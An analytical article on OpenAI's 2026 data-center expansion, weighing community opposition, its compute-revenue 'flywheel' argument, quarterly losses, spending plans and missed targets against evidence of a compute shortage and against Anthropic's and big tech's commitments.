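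Oracle responded to the main complaints in January in *Oracle AI Infrastructure in 2026 and Our Commitment to Local Communities* (Pitcock, 2026). The company promised to either generate its own power or pay for any grid upgrades it needed, and compared its buildings' water use to that of a typical office. Pitcock accepted that concerns about noise and appearance "are valid", but said the sites had wide buffers of land and were no louder than normal farming.

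The companies also offer jobs and money. Pitcock said a campus of about 1 GW would need more than 1,000 permanent employees. That is far fewer than the 6,400 people who worked at the Abilene site each day in September 2025, so a large share of the jobs will end when construction does.

Oracle's fact sheet listed $360 million in payments in place of taxes for Doña Ana County, $50 million for drinking water and wastewater systems, and $6.9 million for community investment funds. The $360 million is a large sum for a county, but it is about 0.2% of the $165 billion that the developers say they may invest over the project's lifetime. The payments are intended for the county, while the land commissioner who refused the pipeline complained that the project would do little for state lands.

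OpenAI has also offered community funding in Ohio and Georgia, and it has tried to change how people talk about data centers. *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reported on the company's preferred name on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections. The name is accurate enough for a site with eight or ten buildings, but it doesn't reduce electricity bills, emissions or noise.

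Three days later, OpenAI made more substantial promises. It said it would pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades, which would address the complaint about bills, and give up non-disclosure agreements. The second promise could matter as much, because residents have little chance to influence a project if they learn about it only after local officials have agreed to it.

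## Why OpenAI says it needs more computing power sooner

OpenAI kept adding sites through 2026, despite the opposition, because its business plan depends on a loop that it described in April as a "flywheel", in which more compute leads to better models, more use, more revenue and then more compute. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, restated the argument in July in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), adding that better models also help engineers cut the cost of serving customers. If every step works, a company that gets compute sooner grows sooner.

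### How much compute OpenAI has

Friar had put numbers on the argument in January 2026, in a post called *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

| Year | Compute available to OpenAI | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion |

OpenAI earned about $10 billion per gigawatt of computing power each year, which Friar took as a sign that computing power determines how much the company can sell. The figures would look the same if OpenAI rented more computers whenever it expected more customers.

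OpenAI's costs put a rough ceiling on how much computing power it was using in 2026. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), so it spent about $21 billion, or $84 billion at an annual rate. At Oracle's average price of about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, that would pay for a little over 6 GW if all of it went on compute. If two-thirds did, OpenAI was using a little over 4 GW. That would be about twice as much as in 2025, but far below the low double digits of gigawatts that OpenAI told investors in April to expect within a year.

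Carroll reported that month that OpenAI's longer-term aim is 30 GW by 2030. To get there from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, its capacity would have to grow about 74% a year, much slower than the tripling of the previous two years. Still, at that rate OpenAI would add nearly 13 GW in 2030 alone, more than all the capacity it had secured for Stargate by April 2026.

### Does more compute make better models?

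Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

That is a small job for a site like Abilene. If each GPU there can sustain about 10^15 operations per second, the 100,000 in the first two buildings could do 10^26 operations in 12 days. OpenAI may train larger models than Anthropic, but it doesn't need 10 GW to train one model of this size.

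Other evidence shows how much developers can gain without more chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest of these models used about one ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, so the ratio between these gains may be different for the biggest systems. Friar gave the example of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised its score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing only the software around the model, which produced a sixth as much text.

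Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Improvement in the models' measured abilities has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

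Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both of his statements can be true, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a company that doubles its research compute and changes nothing else progresses about 37% faster, and one with ten times the compute progresses 2.8 times as fast.

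How much compute matters relative to labor is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the extra research compute is counted. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Compute matters even if METR's figure is right, because the AI systems doing the research also run on chips.

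More computing power therefore helps OpenAI make better models, but with diminishing returns, and a rival with better methods can keep up using less. This is a good argument for having more research capacity soon, but a much weaker one for 30 GW, most of which OpenAI would have to justify by the number of people using its products.

### Do better models bring more use?

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, according to Prime's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The real number of people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Friar's figures on how people use ChatGPT may be more useful. She wrote that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more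 messages a day and use it for about twice as many kinds of work. But if that average covers only the people who kept using ChatGPT, it is little help in estimating how many stopped.

Customers liked GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September. The more capable GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, but some early testers complained that it was almost unusable for complex work, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Sam Altman called it very smart but admitted that the company had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of spending on OpenAI's API, the service through which developers pay to use its models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

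### Does more use bring in more revenue?

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Dina reports that Bloomberg credited the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents.

Revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November, 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for. People inside the company mostly blamed GPT-6.2, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model was available for only the last two weeks of those two months.

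The size of the shortfall helps clear up a dispute about OpenAI's forecasts. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that the $50 billion reported in October was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before. Huxiu describes that earlier $70 billion figure as a forecast for the end of the year. If $50 billion was 20% below plan in November, the plan for that month was about $62 billion, which fits a rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year. Huxiu's version is therefore probably right, which would mean OpenAI had missed a forecast rather than misstated its current sales.

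OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. If its count of weekly users is right, about 8% of them pay. Advertising to the rest brings in revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, about 6% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses account for most of its sales.

Price cuts further weaken the connection between use and revenue. In July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, so customers would have to use it five times as much to keep revenue level. Friar wrote that engineers, helped by another of OpenAI's models, had cut serving costs by 20%. Savings of that size offset only part of such a price cut.

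### Does the revenue pay for more compute?

OpenAI's revenue doesn't yet cover its spending. In the third quarter, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second. But its costs rose by about $4.1 billion between the two quarters, more than the $3.3 billion increase in revenue. Some of that spending was for training models that will earn money later.

In *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, Dina (2026) reports that the Financial Times put the quarterly operating loss higher, at $13.5 billion. The lower figure is adjusted, which usually means it leaves out costs such as shares given to employees.

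The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI expects to burn less in 2027 even though its payments to Oracle should begin then, so it must be assuming that revenue will start growing again.

Investors are funding the loop for now, but they have become harder to persuade. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Huxiu.

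### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Three months later, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the second is not necessarily a cut of more than half.

| Figure | Period | Average per year |
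|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion in commitments | Eight years, to about 2033 | $175 billion |
| $600 billion of spending on compute (February 2026) | To 2030, or about five years | $120 billion |
| $750 billion of spending on compute (July 2026) | To 2030, or about four and a half to five years | $150 billion or a little more |

Spread evenly, the cut was about 30% a year, and OpenAI reversed roughly half of it in July. The yearly figure still overstates the change because OpenAI's spending rises every year, and a plan that runs to 2033 includes three more of the most expensive years.

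The figures probably also measure different things. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $1.4 trillion would build 28 GW, close to the 30 GW that OpenAI wants. The larger figure therefore looks like the full cost of the data centers and chips, whoever pays for them first. The smaller figure is what OpenAI expects to pay by 2030, and it will still be paying suppliers rent on many of those sites years later.

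If OpenAI grows steadily from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it will use about 52 gigawatt-years of computing in between. At Oracle's average price, that would cost about $680 billion, which is between the February and July figures. OpenAI could therefore give investors a much smaller number without cutting its planned capacity, so the change was probably not a retreat. The $600 billion figure is still the more sensible one to judge OpenAI by, because it has an end date and covers money the company itself would pay.

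### The missed targets

On 27 April 2026, two days before OpenAI said it was ahead of schedule, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed its own targets for new users and revenue. The article, *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026), said Friar had told other leaders she was worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. It also said board directors had begun to look more closely at the company's data center deals.

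OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses, according to Michael West Media's *OpenAI falls short of revenue, user targets* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI had also hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It did not announce that it had passed a billion active users until the end of July 2026 (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), about seven months late.

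OpenAI called the report "ridiculous" and said its leaders were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". That answers the claim of a rift between Friar and Altman but not the claim that sales were below plan. Investors took the report seriously, and SoftBank's shares fell 10% the next day, according to Roytburg.

Friar's July post reads differently from the April reply. She wrote that OpenAI bases its investments on evidence such as usage, revenue and signed business contracts, and that the aim "is not to build the most infrastructure". OpenAI uses technical and commercial milestones to help decide when projects go ahead. This differs quite a bit from Brockman's approach in 2025. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that chip partnerships normally start small and grow, but that Brockman wanted an enormous one from the beginning.

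### Short of compute or buying too much?

A company can miss its sales targets and still run short of computing power. Suppose OpenAI cuts a model's price by 80% and customers use it four times as much. Revenue from that model falls by 20%, but the model needs four times the computing power unless it becomes more efficient. Free users also increase computing demand more than revenue, as do agents, which can work for hours on one request. Research uses the same chips. A shortage can itself cause a company to miss its sales targets if slow responses or tight usage limits drive customers away.

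A target is also just a guess made months earlier. A company that planned to triple its sales but only doubled them has missed its target, yet it may still need twice as many computers.

Ordering too much computing capacity takes longer to show than ordering too little. OpenAI has to order capacity years before it arrives, so it could have too little in 2026 and far too much in 2029. The evidence that would distinguish a shortage from a surplus is mostly about prices and idle machines.

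| What to look at | Sign of a shortage | Sign of overbuying | Evidence in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | Buyers pay extra for computers at short notice | Rates fall and servers go unsold | Anthropic paid extra in the third quarter, but rates were reportedly falling by December |
| OpenAI's own prices | Higher prices or tighter usage limits | Discounts that don't lead to enough new use | Large price cuts, followed by strong growth and then none |
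| Utilization, the share of machines in use | Nearly all busy | Many idle, or rented to others | Friar lists it as a measure but gives no figure |
| New contracts | Requests for earlier delivery | Delays and renegotiation | OpenAI signed for 457 megawatts from TensorWave in November |

The best evidence of a shortage comes from Anthropic's accounts. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and said it costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Companies don't pay such a premium when spare machines are plentiful. But around the start of December, The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, so the shortage may be easing.

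OpenAI's complaint in April was therefore believable. It had about a billion users and less than 2 GW at last count, and the whole industry was looking for chips. By December the case was weaker, because revenue had been flat for two months just as the last buildings at Abilene probably came into use. Two months is too short a period to prove that OpenAI has bought too much computing power, but the flat revenue makes the contracts for 2028 and later look riskier, and those contracts can't relieve a shortage in 2026.

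Outsiders could better judge OpenAI's need for more computing power if the company said how it divides what it has between research and customers. Anthropic has proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies publish this split.

### Anthropic, Meta and the cloud providers

Anthropic used to be more cautious than its rivals about buying compute. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for growth that arrived a little late. Within months Anthropic signed some of the largest contracts in the industry. In April it committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud for up to 5 GW, and arranged about 3.5 GW of Google's chips from 2027, according to InterCapital. It also rents computers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month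 until May 2029, although either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895 billion. Using an earlier version of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and still expected Anthropic to need more. Caution had also cost the company money. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, and it named short-term compute as a main reason.

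This is probably the strongest support for OpenAI's strategy, since Anthropic waited, paid more and then made similar commitments. But Anthropic can afford them more easily. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, although Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, and its stock market listing the next month raised another $81 billion.

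Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In March, before it signed the Ohio lease, OpenAI had $665 billion of purchase commitments, about 17 times its annual revenue. Both companies must also pay for the computers for years, while their customers can leave at any time, a weakness that Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

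The largest technology companies are spending more than OpenAI, and faster. At the beginning of 2026, Meta planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon planned about $200 billion. Their plans total about $500 billion for one year, compared with OpenAI's $750 billion through 2030. Some of that money is for warehouses and other things besides AI data centers, and these companies will own what they buy, while OpenAI mostly rents.

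OpenAI cites demand as its reason to build, and its rivals' budgets show that many well-informed companies expect the same demand. Those budgets don't prove that all of the companies are right, because each fears running short of computing power while the others have plenty, and so has a reason to buy even if the industry as a whole is building too much. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon could cover the losses with profits from advertising, shopping and cloud services, but OpenAI would have to ask its investors for more money or its suppliers for more time.
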